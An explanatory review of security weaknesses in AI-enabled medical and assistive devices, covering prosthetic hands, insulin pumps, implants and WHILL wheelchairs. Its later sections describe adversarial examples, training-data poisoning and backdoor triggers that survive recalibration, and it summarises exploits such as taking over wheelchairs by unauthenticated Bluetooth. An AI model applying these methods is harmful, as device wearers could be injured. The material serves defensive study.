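# Security vulnerabilities of AI-enabled medical and assistive devices

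## The devices and the basic security terms

An AI-enabled medical or assistive device uses a model learned from data to interpret signals or choose actions. Examples include some prosthetic hands and legs, some insulin pumps, some implants that record from or stimulate the nervous system, and wheelchairs that steer themselves for part of a journey. Nearly all of them contain small computers, and many also have a radio, a companion phone app and an account on the manufacturer's servers. An attacker might use any of these parts to read the wearer's data, change how the device behaves or stop it. Many of the best-documented vulnerabilities are in ordinary software, in devices with little or no AI, so it matters which parts of a device are learned.

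### One movement of a prosthetic hand

A person who has lost a hand below the elbow still has forearm muscles that once closed the fingers, and these muscles tighten when the person tries to close the missing hand. A tightening muscle gives off a weak electrical signal, which electrodes on the skin can pick up. Measuring that signal is called electromyography, or EMG, and a prosthetic hand that responds to the signal is called a myoelectric hand.

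Miller, Turner and colleagues (2026) fitted five people with a research arm and published the details of its controller in *Assessing Functional Changes With the Integration of Wrist Flexion Into a Myoelectric Prosthesis*. They tried to use the same settings as commercial controllers, so their arm is a reasonable example of how products work when their makers publish less. Eight pairs of electrodes sit in the socket, the cup that holds the prosthesis on the stump. An amplifier enlarges the muscle signals, and a converter turns them into numbers, taking 500 readings a second from each pair.

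A single reading is unreliable because the EMG signal fluctuates even during a steady squeeze. The software therefore collects 200 milliseconds of signal, or 100 readings per electrode pair, and reduces these 800 numbers to 32 features, four per pair. A typical feature is the average size of the signal, $\frac{1}{N}\sum |x_i|$. The window then slides forward by 25 milliseconds and the calculation repeats, so the controller makes 40 decisions a second. A longer window gives steadier features but makes the hand respond more slowly. Earley, Hargrove and Kuiken (2016), in *Dual Window Pattern Recognition Classifier for Improved Partial-Hand Prosthesis Control*, tried to avoid this trade-off with a classifier that switches between long and short windows.

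The learned part comes next. A classifier compares the 32 features with the patterns it holds for five options: no movement, hand open, hand close, and wrist rotation in either direction. Miller and colleagues used linear discriminant analysis, a simple and old method. For each movement $k$ it computes a score

$$s_k = w_k \cdot x + b_k$$

where $x$ is the list of 32 features, $w_k$ is a list of 32 weights and $b_k$ is an offset. The movement with the highest score wins. The weights come from a calibration in which the wearer follows instructions on a screen, or copies the movements of the prosthesis itself, and holds each contraction for about three seconds. From these recordings the software works out the average features for each movement and how the features vary together, and those two things fix the weights. Five movements with 33 numbers each make 165 numbers. Apart from some scaling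 for speed, that is everything the arm has learned, and all of it describes one person.

The classifier's choice then becomes a motor command. The speed depends on how hard the muscles tighten, and a smoothing rule reduces it when the decisions are inconsistent, so one wrong decision out of forty hardly moves the hand. Once the fingers touch the cup, the same muscle signal can set the grip force. For example, in the laboratory set-up of *Tactile feedback is an effective instrument for the training of grasping*, a given percentage of muscle effort produced the same percentage of the hand's full force.

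The wearer closes the control loop by watching the cup, feeling the socket press on the stump, and hearing the motor, then relaxing or squeezing harder. *Osseoperceptive EMG Feedback Improves Grasp Force Control in Myoelectric Prosthetic Hands*, a study from September 2026, reports that people controlled grip force better when extra feedback let them sense their own muscle signal. But a person takes about a fifth of a second to react to what they see, and by then the controller has made about eight more decisions.

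Myoelectric control is also fairly unreliable, even in good conditions. The five people in the Chicago study moved between ten and eleven blocks a minute from one box to another, and some found the version with extra wrist movements harder to control. This matters for security because a wearer whose hand opens at the wrong moment will suspect sweat or a shifted electrode long before an intruder.

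### Which parts are learned, and where they run

Many powered hands contain no learned model. *NLR, MLP, SVM, and LDA*, a 2017 comparison of control methods, describes the usual clinical hand of its time as having electrodes over two opposing muscles and a threshold or proportional rule that uses one muscle to open the hand and the other to close it. To change grips, the wearer tenses both muscles at once. Mohebbian, Nosouhi and colleagues (2021), in *A Comprehensive Review of Myoelectric Prosthesis Control*, trace this kind of control to experiments that included a muscle-controlled hook in 1955.

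Pattern-recognition controllers, which work like the Chicago arm, have been on sale since late 2013. AccessGUDID, the US government's database of medical devices, lists Coapt's *COMPLETE CONTROL System Gen2* as in commercial distribution. The German manufacturer Ottobock sells another, Myo Plus, and in April the US Food and Drug Administration cleared a newer Ottobock controller called myosmart. The published summary of that clearance (FDA, 2026) says that the control unit learns and stores the individual's muscle signals, and that the wearer can repeat the calibration whenever necessary. The review by Mohebbian and colleagues found that such algorithms usually need retuning each time the wearer takes the arm off and puts it back on. The learned part of the hand is therefore stored in memory that its makers designed for frequent rewriting.

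Newer research uses larger models. *Feature extraction for LSTM-based finger-joint angle estimation from sEMG* (2026) tests a neural network that estimates finger-joint angles continuously instead of choosing from a short list. Its best estimates had a correlation of about 0.78 with the real angles, and its designers had to balance accuracy against the limited memory of a processor small enough to fit in a prosthesis.

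Different steps of the software run in different places. In Myo Plus, according to the 2019 FDA summary reproduced by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, a control unit in the forearm of the prosthesis takes signals from up to eight electrodes, processes them and drives the hand, so a wearer can still hold a cup if their phone battery dies.

Wearers and technicians use the phone between movements. According to its product page, Ottobock's *connectgrip* app for myosmart displays muscle signals live, records movements for calibration, and can temporarily switch off individual components or the whole prosthesis. The wearer or technician must log in with an online account to use it. Other makers rely more on the cloud, meaning servers that the maker owns or rents. Esper Bionics describes its hand as self-learning and says it upgrades and personalises the control of its devices through its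 cloud platform.

In the laboratory set-ups for both feedback experiments above, a desktop or personal computer did the processing and exchanged data with the equipment over Bluetooth, a short-range radio standard. The radio link was therefore part of the control loop, and a lost connection would have interrupted the grip. Results from such a set-up do not necessarily apply to a hand that does its own processing.

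### The same loop in other devices

An automated insulin delivery system measures glucose under the skin every few minutes, forecasts its level and tells a pump how much insulin to release. This control loop is slow. Insulin works for hours and a dose cannot be undone, so the user makes corrections mainly by heeding alarms, eating sugar or switching to manual control. Commercial dosing software consists mostly of formulas written by engineers, with a few settings that adjust to the user's recent insulin needs.

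Neurostimulators send electrical pulses to nerves or the brain, for example to reduce the tremor of Parkinson's disease. Older models pulse at constant settings. Adaptive ones record brain activity and change the stimulation when a certain rhythm crosses a threshold. A clinician usually sets that threshold, so these devices also involve little machine learning. By contrast, brain-computer interfaces that turn neural activity into the movement of a cursor or a robotic arm use a decoder that is entirely learned and needs calibration to each user. People have used these interfaces mainly in clinical trials.

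Most powered wheelchairs only follow a joystick. Self-driving ones measure distances to walls and people, plan a path and drive the wheels, though the occupant can usually stop the chair. Distance measurement and path planning can run on fixed rules, but recognising a person or a kerb in a camera image requires a learned model. Chairs that use such models are still largely a research subject.

*Artificial Intelligence Applications in Medical Devices for Personalized Health Care Solutions* (Mohanadas, Manikandan and colleagues, 2026), a review of studies from 2016 to 2023, describes implants and wearables that adjust treatment as the patient's data change. A device with one threshold and no learned model also fits that description, so the label "AI" needs some care.

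### An invented hand

Manufacturers rarely publish complete parts lists, so this table describes an invented hand whose parts are all known. The hand has only parts with counterparts in real products. It is called "the example hand".

| Part | What it does | Where it runs | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluetooth chip | Carries settings, calibration data and updates between hand and phone | In the hand | A chip company, which also supplies the radio software |
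| Real-time operating system | Makes sure that urgent tasks, such as motor commands, run on time | In the hand | An open-source project |
| Model runtime | Loads the trained model and computes its output | In the hand | An open-source project |
| Phone app | Runs calibration, shows signals, changes grips, switches the hand off, passes on updates | On the wearer's phone | The hand's manufacturer, using bought-in and free libraries |
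| Cloud account | Stores the wearer's profile and recordings, offers updates | On rented servers | The hand's manufacturer |
| Training toolkit | Trains the starting model on recordings from many people | On the manufacturer's computers | An open-source project |

The example hand uses a small neural network instead of the 165 numbers of the Chicago arm. The manufacturer trains the network once for everybody, and calibration then refits its last layer to the wearer. Updates go from the cloud servers to the phone, and from there to the hand by radio. The manufacturer wrote the app, the server software and the control code that connects the hand's parts, while everything else in the hand came from other people.

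### Vulnerabilities, exploits and scores

A vulnerability is a weakness in design, code or configuration that someone could use to make a device do something it should not. For example, the software in the Bluetooth chip might mishandle one kind of malformed message, causing the chip to freeze. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability. A vulnerability can exist for years without a known exploit, and during that time people have to judge how dangerous it is.

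How much the weakness matters depends on the threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they can reach and know, and what they want. Elsayed (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Virtual and Robotic Assistive Systems*, distinguishes an attacker who is physically near, one who works over a network, and one who has taken over another device in the home. A stranger on a train could send the malformed message to the example hand. A thief with the wearer's cloud password could reach the stored recordings from another continent without using the message. An abusive partner who knows the phone's passcode may be able to use the app's off switch without exploiting any vulnerability.

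The attack surface is all the points where an attacker can feed data or commands into the system or take data out. For the example hand, these are the radio, the app, the account login, the update route, the training toolkit and the recordings that go into it. The electrodes are also part of the attack surface, because a learned model can misread a deliberately altered signal. Elsayed, whose framework draws on published work and covers assistive robots in general, also says the chain from perception to movement needs security controls, since an error there can lead to an unsafe action.

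Once somebody reports the chip's weakness, it can receive a CVE number, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, which identifies it in a public catalogue. The entry would describe the chip's software, and it might not mention the hand at all. A severity score from 0 to 10 usually accompanies it, under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS. Version 3.1, which many advisories still use although a version 4.0 exists, adds up how easy the flaw is to use and how much damage it does:

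- Ease of use is 8.22 × 0.62 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 2.84. The factors stand for an attacker within radio range, an attack without special conditions, no need for a login, and no action by the victim.
- Damage is 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.60, for a part that stops working completely while its data stay secret and unaltered.

The sum is 6.43, which the rules round up to 6.5, a "medium" score. If the attacker could send the message over the internet, 0.85 would replace 0.62 and the score would be 7.5, or "high". The calculation does not include bodily harm, so the chip scores 6.5 whether it is in a desk lamp or in a prosthetic hand holding a pan of boiling water. Users can adjust the score for their own circumstances, but the public catalogue normally lists the unadjusted score.

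### Safety, security and the body

Safety is protection from accidents, and security is protection from adversaries. The two overlap, but a measure that provides one can fail to provide the other. The smoothing rule in the Chicago arm works because wrong decisions occur singly and at random, so it would do little against an attacker who could produce forty in a row. The same arm has physical stops that keep the wrist from turning too far, and these work against both accidents and attacks because software cannot override them. Sometimes a safety measure creates a security risk. Ottobock rightly presents the off switch in its app as a safety feature, but an attacker could use it to disable someone's arm. The published summary for myosmart lists tests of electrical safety, battery safety, software development and wireless communication but names no security test, although a short public summary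 need not list everything the regulator saw.

Security engineers classify the damage from an attack as loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality is lost when someone learns information they should not have. In *Idiobionics*, Darfoor, Pilarski and Kacsmar (2026) recorded forearm movement from twelve volunteers who walked, jogged on the spot, sat and stood. They adapted a publicly available model to eleven of the volunteers and used it to identify the activities of the twelfth, repeating the test for each volunteer. The model was right 83% of the time on average, with a range from 57% to 96%, compared with about 25% for random guessing. The volunteers had no reported physical limitations and did each activity for thirty seconds in a laboratory, and the test assumed that the attacker already had the data. The study supports the limited point that movement data from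 an arm can reveal what the wearer is doing, and over weeks such data could reveal a daily routine.

Integrity is lost when somebody alters data, settings or software. If somebody swapped the stored patterns for "open" and "close" in the example hand, the wearer would drop the cup when they tried to hold it. In an insulin pump, a loss of integrity could cause a wrong dose, which the user might notice only when they felt ill.

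Availability is lost when the device stops working. A prosthetic hand might go limp, or stay closed around the handle of a moving bus. If an insulin pump stops, glucose climbs over hours, and if a neurostimulator stops, symptoms return. Replacing a flawed device is often impractical. Darfoor and colleagues point out that an insurer may have paid $100,000 for a limb made to fit one person, with few alternatives on the market, so a wearer who learns of a flaw may have to keep wearing the limb.

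## Ways into a device: radio links, apps, cloud services and updates

The CVSS scoring rules recognise four distances between an attacker and a device. A physical attacker touches the device, a local one already has some kind of session on it, an adjacent one is within radio range or on the same local network, and a network attacker can be anywhere in the world. In *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces* (*Neuroethics*, 2025), Schroder, Sirbu and colleagues used these distances to build a hypothetical threat model for brain implants, which they did not test by attacking a device. In their model, a typical patient with a wirelessly connected implant mostly attracts low-skilled opportunists, while a famous patient would face more targeted attacks. They argue that the need for surgery keeps most attackers away from the hardware, so the main danger comes through the network.

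The same approach works for devices outside the skull. The table shows the most an attacker could gain at each entry point if nothing else stopped them.

| Entry point | Who can reach it | From how far | What they could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range radio | Anyone with a suitable transmitter | Centimetres to tens of metres | Every function that the device offers by radio |
| Phone app | Anyone who holds the unlocked phone or has planted software on it | Anywhere, once the phone is under their control | Everything the owner can do in the app |
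| Cloud account | Anyone with the password, or anyone at all if the service has a flaw | Anywhere | Data on one user or all of them, and control if the cloud can send commands |
| Clinic programming tool | Clinic staff, thieves, buyers of used equipment | The implant's radio range, or further if the tool is on a network | The patient's treatment settings |
| Software update | Anyone who can alter an update or pass off their own | Anywhere along the update's route | Lasting control of the whole device |
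| Physical port | Carers, technicians, thieves | Touching distance | Stored data, and sometimes the software |

### Short-range radio

An implantable defibrillator monitors the heartbeat and gives an electric shock when the rhythm becomes dangerous. According to Schneier's *Hacking Medical Devices*, makers put radios in these implants so that doctors can monitor and adjust them without surgery. In *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators* (2008), Halperin, Heydt-Benjamin and colleagues studied a model that had entered the US market in 2003. They worked out part of the protocol between the implant and the clinic's programming unit by recording the signals. They then imitated the programming unit with a software radio, a general-purpose radio whose behaviour depends on its program.

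Halperin and colleagues considered an attacker with a commercial programming unit, one who only listened, and one who transmitted with other equipment. The listener could pick up the patient's name and medical details because the implant did not encrypt them. The attacker who transmitted could change settings, switch off treatment, and order a test shock that can cause a dangerous heart rhythm. The team ran these attacks on a laboratory bench from a few centimetres away and did not try to extend the range. The study showed that the implant obeyed commands without checking who sent them, but it did not show that a stranger could do the same to someone in a crowd.

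Seventeen years later, in 2025, the security firm QED Secure Solutions found a similar omission when it examined two electric wheelchairs at its annual hackathon. The chairs were the Model C2 and Model F from the Japanese company WHILL. The occupant steers with a joystick, but a phone app can also drive the chair. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the finding on 30 December 2025 in *WHILL Model C2 Electric Wheelchairs and Model F Power Chairs*. Anyone in Bluetooth range could pair with either chair, drive it, override its speed restrictions and change its settings, without a password or any action by the owner.

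QED's researchers steered a WHILL wheelchair with a keyboard and a game controller, according to SecurityWeek's *Researchers Expose WHILL Wheelchair Safety Risks via Remote Hacking*. They disabled safety features to drive it faster than its remote control is supposed to allow, and wrote an exploit that automatically takes over any WHILL chair nearby. A video that SecurityWeek reviewed showed a chair going off a flight of stairs at high speed. QED co-founder Billy Rios said an attacker might be able to keep control after the chair leaves Bluetooth range, but his team did not demonstrate this.

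According to the FDA's summary for the Model C2, the chair has a wireless range of 10 metres and a top speed of 8 km/h, and its joystick takes priority over the app. That priority helps an occupant who has a hand on the joystick and reacts in time. At top speed the chair covers about 2.2 metres a second, so an occupant near a staircase may have only a second to react.

CISA's *CVE-2025-14346* (2026) rates the flaw 9.8, or "critical". That score assumes an attacker can be anywhere on the internet, but the entry describes an attack that requires being within radio range. Accounting for range would lower the score to 8.8, or "high". Neither score accounts for physical hazards such as stairs.

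WHILL needed three rounds to repair the flaw. On 29 December 2025 it stopped the app from making unauthorised changes to speed profiles, made moving chairs ignore unlock commands, and made the app's configuration files harder to read. None of these changes, as CISA lists them, makes the chair check who is connecting. Rios told SecurityWeek that QED had not received the update and could not verify whether it worked. In its *Notice* of 12 January 2026, WHILL called the vulnerability "theoretical" and said it had promptly mitigated it. The company knew of no victims, but a working exploit existed.

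In the second round, on 23 March, WHILL's *Voluntary Safety Notice* (2026) offered owners firmware (the software stored in the chair) that turned Bluetooth off, and warned that unauthorised access could lead to serious injury or death. With Bluetooth off, owners could still drive with the joystick but could not use the app, the remote control or the wireless key. CISA issued a revised advisory the next day. An unofficial copy of the FDA's recall data (2026) lists the Model F recall as Class I, the most serious category. *WHILL, INC.: WHILL Model C2*, a page on the unofficial recall site ClaimWatch, lists 4,685 affected Model C2 units.

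In the third round, WHILL restored Bluetooth with stronger protection, which the FDA cleared on 12 June. The clearance summary lists the old chair's Bluetooth security as level 1 and the new one's as level 3. On Bluetooth's scale, level 1 means no protection, level 3 requires authentication when two devices pair and encryption afterwards, and level 4 adds a stronger way of agreeing on keys. The clearance letter names only the Model C2, but WHILL's *Urgent Medical Device Correction* (2026) announced the firmware for both models on 29 June. Owners in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region got it a month later, according to WHILL's *Notice* of 31 July. They have to install it themselves through the app, and a chair without it remains vulnerable. The FDA reviewed what WHILL submitted, and no independent team appears to have published a test of the repaired chairs.

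Even an authenticated radio link can be vulnerable while two devices are pairing. The FDA's *Cybersecurity* page includes a September 2022 warning about Medtronic's MiniMed 600 series insulin pumps, which communicate by radio with a glucose sensor's transmitter and a blood glucose meter. Someone nearby while the user was pairing these parts could have gained access and made the pump deliver too much or too little insulin. One pump in the series, the 670G, adjusts insulin automatically, but the weakness was in the communication protocol, not the dosing calculation. Because an attacker would have to be nearby during pairing, doing it at home removes most of the opportunity. The FDA says it knows of no injuries, deaths or deliberate targeting of devices in clinical use in any of the cases on that page.

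### The phone app

An attacker who controls the phone does not have to be near the device, because the phone connects the internet to the radio link. The attacker can do whatever the app can do, which for WHILL wheelchairs includes driving the chair.

A check inside an app does not stop an attacker who writes their own program. Owners add a WHILL chair to the app with a device ID and a password, which the company supplies on a label. QED needed no credentials, so the chair itself cannot have been enforcing the password. Making the app's configuration files harder to read might slow down somebody who is still studying the chair, but would not stop somebody who already knows the commands.

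### The cloud account

The Russian company Motorica makes a powered prosthetic arm that turns muscle contractions into finger movements. The security company Kaspersky examined the arm in 2019 and published the results on its research site, Securelist, as *How to Attack and Defend a Prosthetic Arm*. Each arm has its own SIM card and sends statistics, such as the size of movements and the arm's position, to a cloud service that monitors every registered arm.

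The researchers found no vulnerabilities in the code that controls the arm's movements, but they found several in the cloud service. The arm sent its data without encryption, so anyone who intercepted the data could read it. Mistakes in how the service handled accounts and checked input would have let a remote attacker obtain the logins and passwords of all the arms and administrators in plain text. The attacker could also have added or deleted administrators, injected commands into the database, or reached Motorica's internal network through the administrators.

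A single flaw in the cloud therefore affected every registered user, whereas an attacker using a radio link has to find victims one at a time. But an attacker in the cloud could not have moved an arm's fingers, because data went only from the arm to the cloud. Motorica told the researchers that it planned to send data to the arms too. If it did so without fixing the account flaws, an attacker might be able to control the arms as well as steal data.

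The clean result for the arm's own code calls for some caution, because the arm that Kaspersky tested had only basic functions and Securelist does not explain how the team searched the code. The researchers also did not study in depth the data passing between the muscle sensors and the arm, or possible connections to phones and payment systems. The study therefore gives good evidence about Motorica's web service but rather little about attacks on the control of a hand.

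### The clinic's programming tool

Clinicians adjust a pacemaker, defibrillator or neurostimulator with a programmer, a small computer that communicates with the implant by radio. An attacker who steals, borrows or buys one doesn't need to work out the communication protocol. Schroder and colleagues note that older medical devices treat any access as authorised, so a programmer may work as well for an attacker as for a clinician. The attacker would still have to get near the patient.

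A programmer connected to a network can also be attacked from further away, and tampering with it could affect every patient whose implant it adjusts. According to the FDA, Medtronic released an update in October 2018 to address vulnerabilities in the programmers for its heart implants. Five months later, the agency warned about the wireless technology that connects Medtronic's heart implants to clinic programmers and home monitors, but recommended that patients and doctors keep using the devices. The FDA had already dealt with flaws in heart implants made by St. Jude Medical, which later became part of Abbott.

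Schroder and colleagues recommend two kinds of login for brain implants, one for viewing data and one for changing settings. Staff would use the second only from trusted devices, and the patient could reset or block either. Separating the logins would limit the damage from a stolen viewing login, but emergency staff who have never met the patient may need access, which makes strict rules hard to apply.

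### Software updates

An update replaces the instructions a device follows, so an attacker who can install their own version controls everything the software controls, even after leaving. The usual protection is code signing, in which the manufacturer attaches a digital signature that only it can produce and the device refuses software without a valid one. Rios told SecurityWeek that WHILL's chairs lacked code signing, and WHILL listed firmware updates among the functions that an unintended person might reach. However, QED's published demonstrations involved driving the chair, and there is no public report of anyone installing malicious firmware on a WHILL chair.

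Schroder and colleagues list two dangers from updates: a faulty one that disables the implant and a malicious one that takes it over. They class both, along with unauthorised changes to settings, as unique to brain-computer interfaces. That seems wrong, because the wheelchairs also exposed their update function and the defibrillator also accepted changes to its settings. However, brain implants are unusually hard to restore. A disabled implant may require surgery, and designers expect these devices to run for 12 to 15 years with no physical access. Schroder and colleagues therefore want manufacturers to check updates during download, transfer and installation, and to let the implant return to the last working version if something goes wrong.

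Removing the update route would not solve the problem, because the device's flaws could then never be fixed. But an update may have to arrive through the part that needs repair. WHILL sent new firmware to its wheelchairs over Bluetooth, so owners who had turned Bluetooth off in March had to turn it on again to get the fix.

### Physical access

Users are sometimes separated from their assistive devices, for example when they take off a prosthetic hand at night or hand a wheelchair over to airline staff. Someone alone with a device may be able to connect to a service port, copy its memory or press its buttons. Owners who have disabled Bluetooth on a WHILL wheelchair can turn it back on with the joystick controls, according to WHILL's instructions, so anyone else with physical access to the chair can too.

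The external parts of an implant system are easier to reach than the implant itself. Schroder and colleagues mention that some older brain-computer interfaces have memory card slots. They also cite an earlier survey in which seven leading products did not support encryption for stored or transmitted data. Anyone who took a memory card or companion computer from such a system could probably read the data on it.

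### The insulin pumps that patients opened up

In the cases so far, the owner loses little more than some convenience when the manufacturer closes the vulnerability. Old insulin pumps are harder to judge. According to Schroder and colleagues, Li and colleagues demonstrated the first remote attacks on an insulin pump in 2011. In June 2019 the FDA warned of cybersecurity risks in certain Medtronic MiniMed Paradigm pumps and recommended that patients replace them with better-protected models. Medtronic could not fix the old pumps with an update. These pumps accepted radio commands without cryptographically checking the sender, so a person nearby with the right equipment could have changed the dose.

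Some people with type 1 diabetes had been deliberately using the same weakness for years. From about 2015, a volunteer project called OpenAPS published designs for a home-built automated dosing system. A small computer took over the forecasting and sent the pump radio commands to briefly raise or lower the background flow of insulin. Early versions used formulas rather than a learned model. The FDA approved the first comparable commercial product, Medtronic's 670G, in September 2016. Later pumps rejected such commands, so some patients looked for older ones second-hand.

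The pump could not distinguish the owner's computer from a stranger's. Whether it was reasonable to keep using one depends on how the nightly benefit compares with the risk of an attack, which required a skilled person nearby who wanted to hurt that particular wearer. Many users reported steadier glucose levels and better sleep, but they were motivated people describing their own results, so the early reports probably overstate what an average patient would gain. Still, the FDA knew of no attacks, and a pump without automation also has risks, since glucose can fall dangerously low while the wearer sleeps.

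The home-built systems guarded against accidents by making each temporary change expire, so the pump returned to its normal programme if the computer crashed. This would not have stopped an attacker, who could have sent the command again. The harm on record came from a malfunction, when an unauthorised combination of diabetes devices contributed to an insulin overdose, and in May 2019 the FDA warned against such combinations.

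The old pumps accepted commands from other equipment without checking whose equipment it was. Only the missing check is a vulnerability, so I think the solution is to add one rather than block all outside commands. A pump could ask its owner, on its own screen, to approve a controller and then ignore all others, which would allow automated dosing and keep strangers out. The FDA took a step towards this in February 2019, when it authorised the first insulin pump designed to work with other manufacturers' controllers.

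People still disagree about who should be allowed to approve a controller. Limiting approval to the manufacturer or regulator would eliminate home-built systems, along with any benefits to their users. If owners can approve controllers, they could be tricked or pressured into approving the wrong one, or could approve badly written software. Security rules alone can't settle this, because the question also involves owners' right to take risks with their own bodies.

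### What learning adds

None of the attacks described above depended on a learned model. QED drove chairs that people steer with joysticks, Kaspersky's findings concerned a web service, and the 2008 defibrillator and the Paradigm pumps did not authenticate commands. This is strong evidence that connectivity alone can make a device vulnerable. It is much weaker evidence about the safety of the learned parts, because researchers have mostly not tested them. For example, Rios said QED had not yet examined WHILL's self-driving chair.

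Comparing two versions of the example hand can show what learning adds. One uses the old two-muscle rule and the other uses the small neural network. Both can have a radio, an app, a cloud account, updates and a service port.

| | Hand with a simple rule | Hand with a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Electrodes over two muscles | Often eight pairs of electrodes, and more sensors in some designs |
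| Signals sent to the manufacturer | Little need for any | Recordings that help to train or improve the model |
| Personal settings | A few thresholds | Many weights, which each calibration rewrites |
| Imported software | Radio software, operating system, app libraries | The same, plus a model runtime and a training toolkit |
| Worth copying | Very little | The trained model |

More sensors give an attacker more places to introduce a false signal, though for electrodes the attacker would usually have to be close to the wearer's body. Adding sensors has a larger effect on how much data the device produces. Eight electrode pairs at 500 readings a second, with two bytes per reading, produce about 29 megabytes an hour, or nearly 350 megabytes in a twelve-hour day. A manufacturer could use that much muscle data to improve a model, but has no obvious use for it if the device follows a simple rule.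 The difference is one of degree, since Motorica's arm uploaded movement data without any stated plan to train a model on them.

Retraining a prosthetic hand creates a less obvious problem. The manufacturer can sign its firmware because it knows what the firmware should contain, but it cannot sign a wearer's calibration in advance because the weights do not exist until the wearer has made the movements. The hand therefore has to accept new weights from outside the signed software, and its protection depends on checking who is sending them and whether they are plausible. A clinician can spot an absurd value when there are only two thresholds, but nobody can check hundreds of weights by eye.

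How much software a device imports depends on the size of its model as well as on whether it has one. The 165 numbers in the Chicago arm's model need only multiplication and addition, which a manufacturer can write in a few lines of code. A neural network usually comes with a third-party runtime, and any flaw in that runtime becomes a flaw in the hand. The training toolkit stays on the manufacturer's computers, but an attacker who tampered with it could alter the model in every hand the company ships.

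The model itself can also be a target. In a white-box attack, someone who has copied the model from a hand or a cloud server studies it to look for signals that it misreads. In the example hand, calibration changes only the last layer, so a copy from one hand would reveal most of the model in all the others. Weights stolen from the Chicago arm would describe only one person.

AI enlarges a device's attack surface if everything else stays the same, but in real products other things often differ. Ottobock's control units learn the wearer's muscle signals and store them in the prosthesis, so the learning does not require a connection to a server. With its wireless functions turned off, a hand that learns this way would give a remote attacker fewer ways in than a hand without AI that has a SIM card and a badly written cloud service.

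## Attacks on sensor signals and learned models

An attacker can also change what a device's sensors measure without altering its software. Suppose the example hand has a well-protected radio, signed updates and no programming mistakes. The wearer tenses the muscles that open the hand, but interference at the electrodes slightly changes the features. The network calculates its scores correctly from those features, and "close" gets the highest score. The model learned the boundary between "open" and "close" from a limited set of recordings, and it always outputs a movement, even for signals unlike any of them.

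### How a small change misleads a model

Sweat and shifted electrodes cause such errors by accident. An attacker can search for them on purpose, and the result is an adversarial example: an input altered slightly and deliberately so that a learned model misreads it. The usual formula describes the search:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \; L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original signal, $f$ is the model and $y$ is the correct answer. The loss $L$ rises as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most, while keeping its size $\|\delta\|$ within a limit $\varepsilon$. This attack is untargeted, because the attacker accepts any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a particular wrong answer $t$ and looks for the change that minimizes $L(f(x+\delta),\,t)$.

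The simple classifier in the Chicago arm shows why a chosen change does more damage than random noise of the same size. The gap between its scores for "open" and "close" is a weighted sum of 32 features, plus a constant. Suppose every weight is about the same size $c$, and an attacker can shift each feature by at most $\varepsilon$. An attacker who knows which weights are positive and which are negative can make every shift reduce the gap, by $32\,\varepsilon c$ in total. Random shifts mostly cancel out and typically add up to $\sqrt{32}\,\varepsilon c$, or about $5.7\,\varepsilon c$. Knowing the model therefore makes the attack nearly six times as strong as random noise, and the advantage grows with the number of features. In practice the attacker changes the signal rather than the features, and may be unable to produce the ideal combination of shifts.

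In a white-box attack, the attacker has a copy of the neural network and can calculate how the loss responds to each input number, change the input slightly in the direction that increases the loss most, and repeat. A black-box attacker can only feed in signals and observe the outputs. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2021) calls this the most realistic case and also the hardest. The attacker can use the device's outputs to train a substitute model, then design inputs that fool the substitute. These inputs often fool the device too, because an input that fools one model tends to fool others that do the same task.

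In research on images, limiting the size of the change keeps it invisible to people, and the same idea works for heart recordings. Wu and colleagues describe a study by Han and colleagues in which altered recordings changed a model's diagnosis in 74% of the cases it had previously got right, and two medical specialists could not see the alterations. Invisibility matters less for a prosthetic hand because nobody looks at its raw signal. The size of the change still matters, since a transmitter has limited power and software can detect a large disturbance more easily.

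### Evasion, poisoning and hidden triggers

Changing the signal while a device is in use is called evasion. Its effect normally ends when the interference ends. Poisoning means tampering with the data a model learns from, so the resulting errors continue after the attacker has left.

Evasion is usually easier than poisoning because it takes fewer altered inputs, according to Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2024) in *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems*. They examined 20 FDA-authorised AI-enabled products and found that most of those open to poisoning were in hospitals or diagnostic centres. Shared sensors there collect data from many patients, so an attacker who controlled the sensors for long enough could affect many people.

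The example hand learns from the manufacturer's recordings and from the wearer's calibration, and an attacker could poison either. Tampering with the recordings could affect every hand the company ships. Interfering with a calibration would affect only one wearer, but it might take just a few seconds, because each contraction in the Chicago arm lasts about three seconds. The error would stay in the hand's memory until the next calibration, though a wearer who found the hand hard to control would probably recalibrate it, which limits the damage.

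A hidden trigger, also called a backdoor, is harder to notice. The attacker poisons the training data so that the model works normally until its input contains a particular pattern, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. Ordinary accuracy tests miss the trigger because the test data do not contain the pattern. In an experiment that Wu and colleagues review, Meng and colleagues used brief pulses as the trigger for models that interpret brain signals. The attacker did not need to know anything about the user's signal, including when it started. Wu and colleagues considered this the most practical attack on brain-computer interfaces published by 2021.

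Retraining a model does not necessarily remove a trigger. Wang and colleagues, whose work appears in the same review, designed triggers that survived when someone else adapted the model to a new task, and tested them on heartbeat recordings and brain scans. Calibrating the example hand refits only the last layer, so a trigger learned in earlier layers could survive every calibration. The trigger would be part of the model's weights, whereas malicious code in a model file attacks the software that loads the model.

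### Changing what a speller types

Researchers have studied attacks on brain signals for longer than attacks on muscle signals. Most work on brain-signal attacks uses electroencephalography (EEG), which measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. An EEG speller lets people who cannot speak or move type by looking at characters on a screen.

In *Tiny noise, big mistakes*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) attacked two kinds of speller. The first shows 36 characters in a grid and flashes the rows and columns in turn. A flash on the character the user is watching produces a small rise in voltage about a third of a second later, and a trained classifier finds the row and column with the strongest response. For each character, the researchers calculated a fixed disturbance from the training recordings and added it in software to new recordings.

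The speller typed the attacker's character more than 90% of the time on average. The main test used recordings from only two people, but the attack also worked on recordings from eight people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually causes paralysis. The disturbance had less than 1% of the brain signal's power. Random noise of the same energy had almost no effect, which is consistent with the calculation for the Chicago arm.

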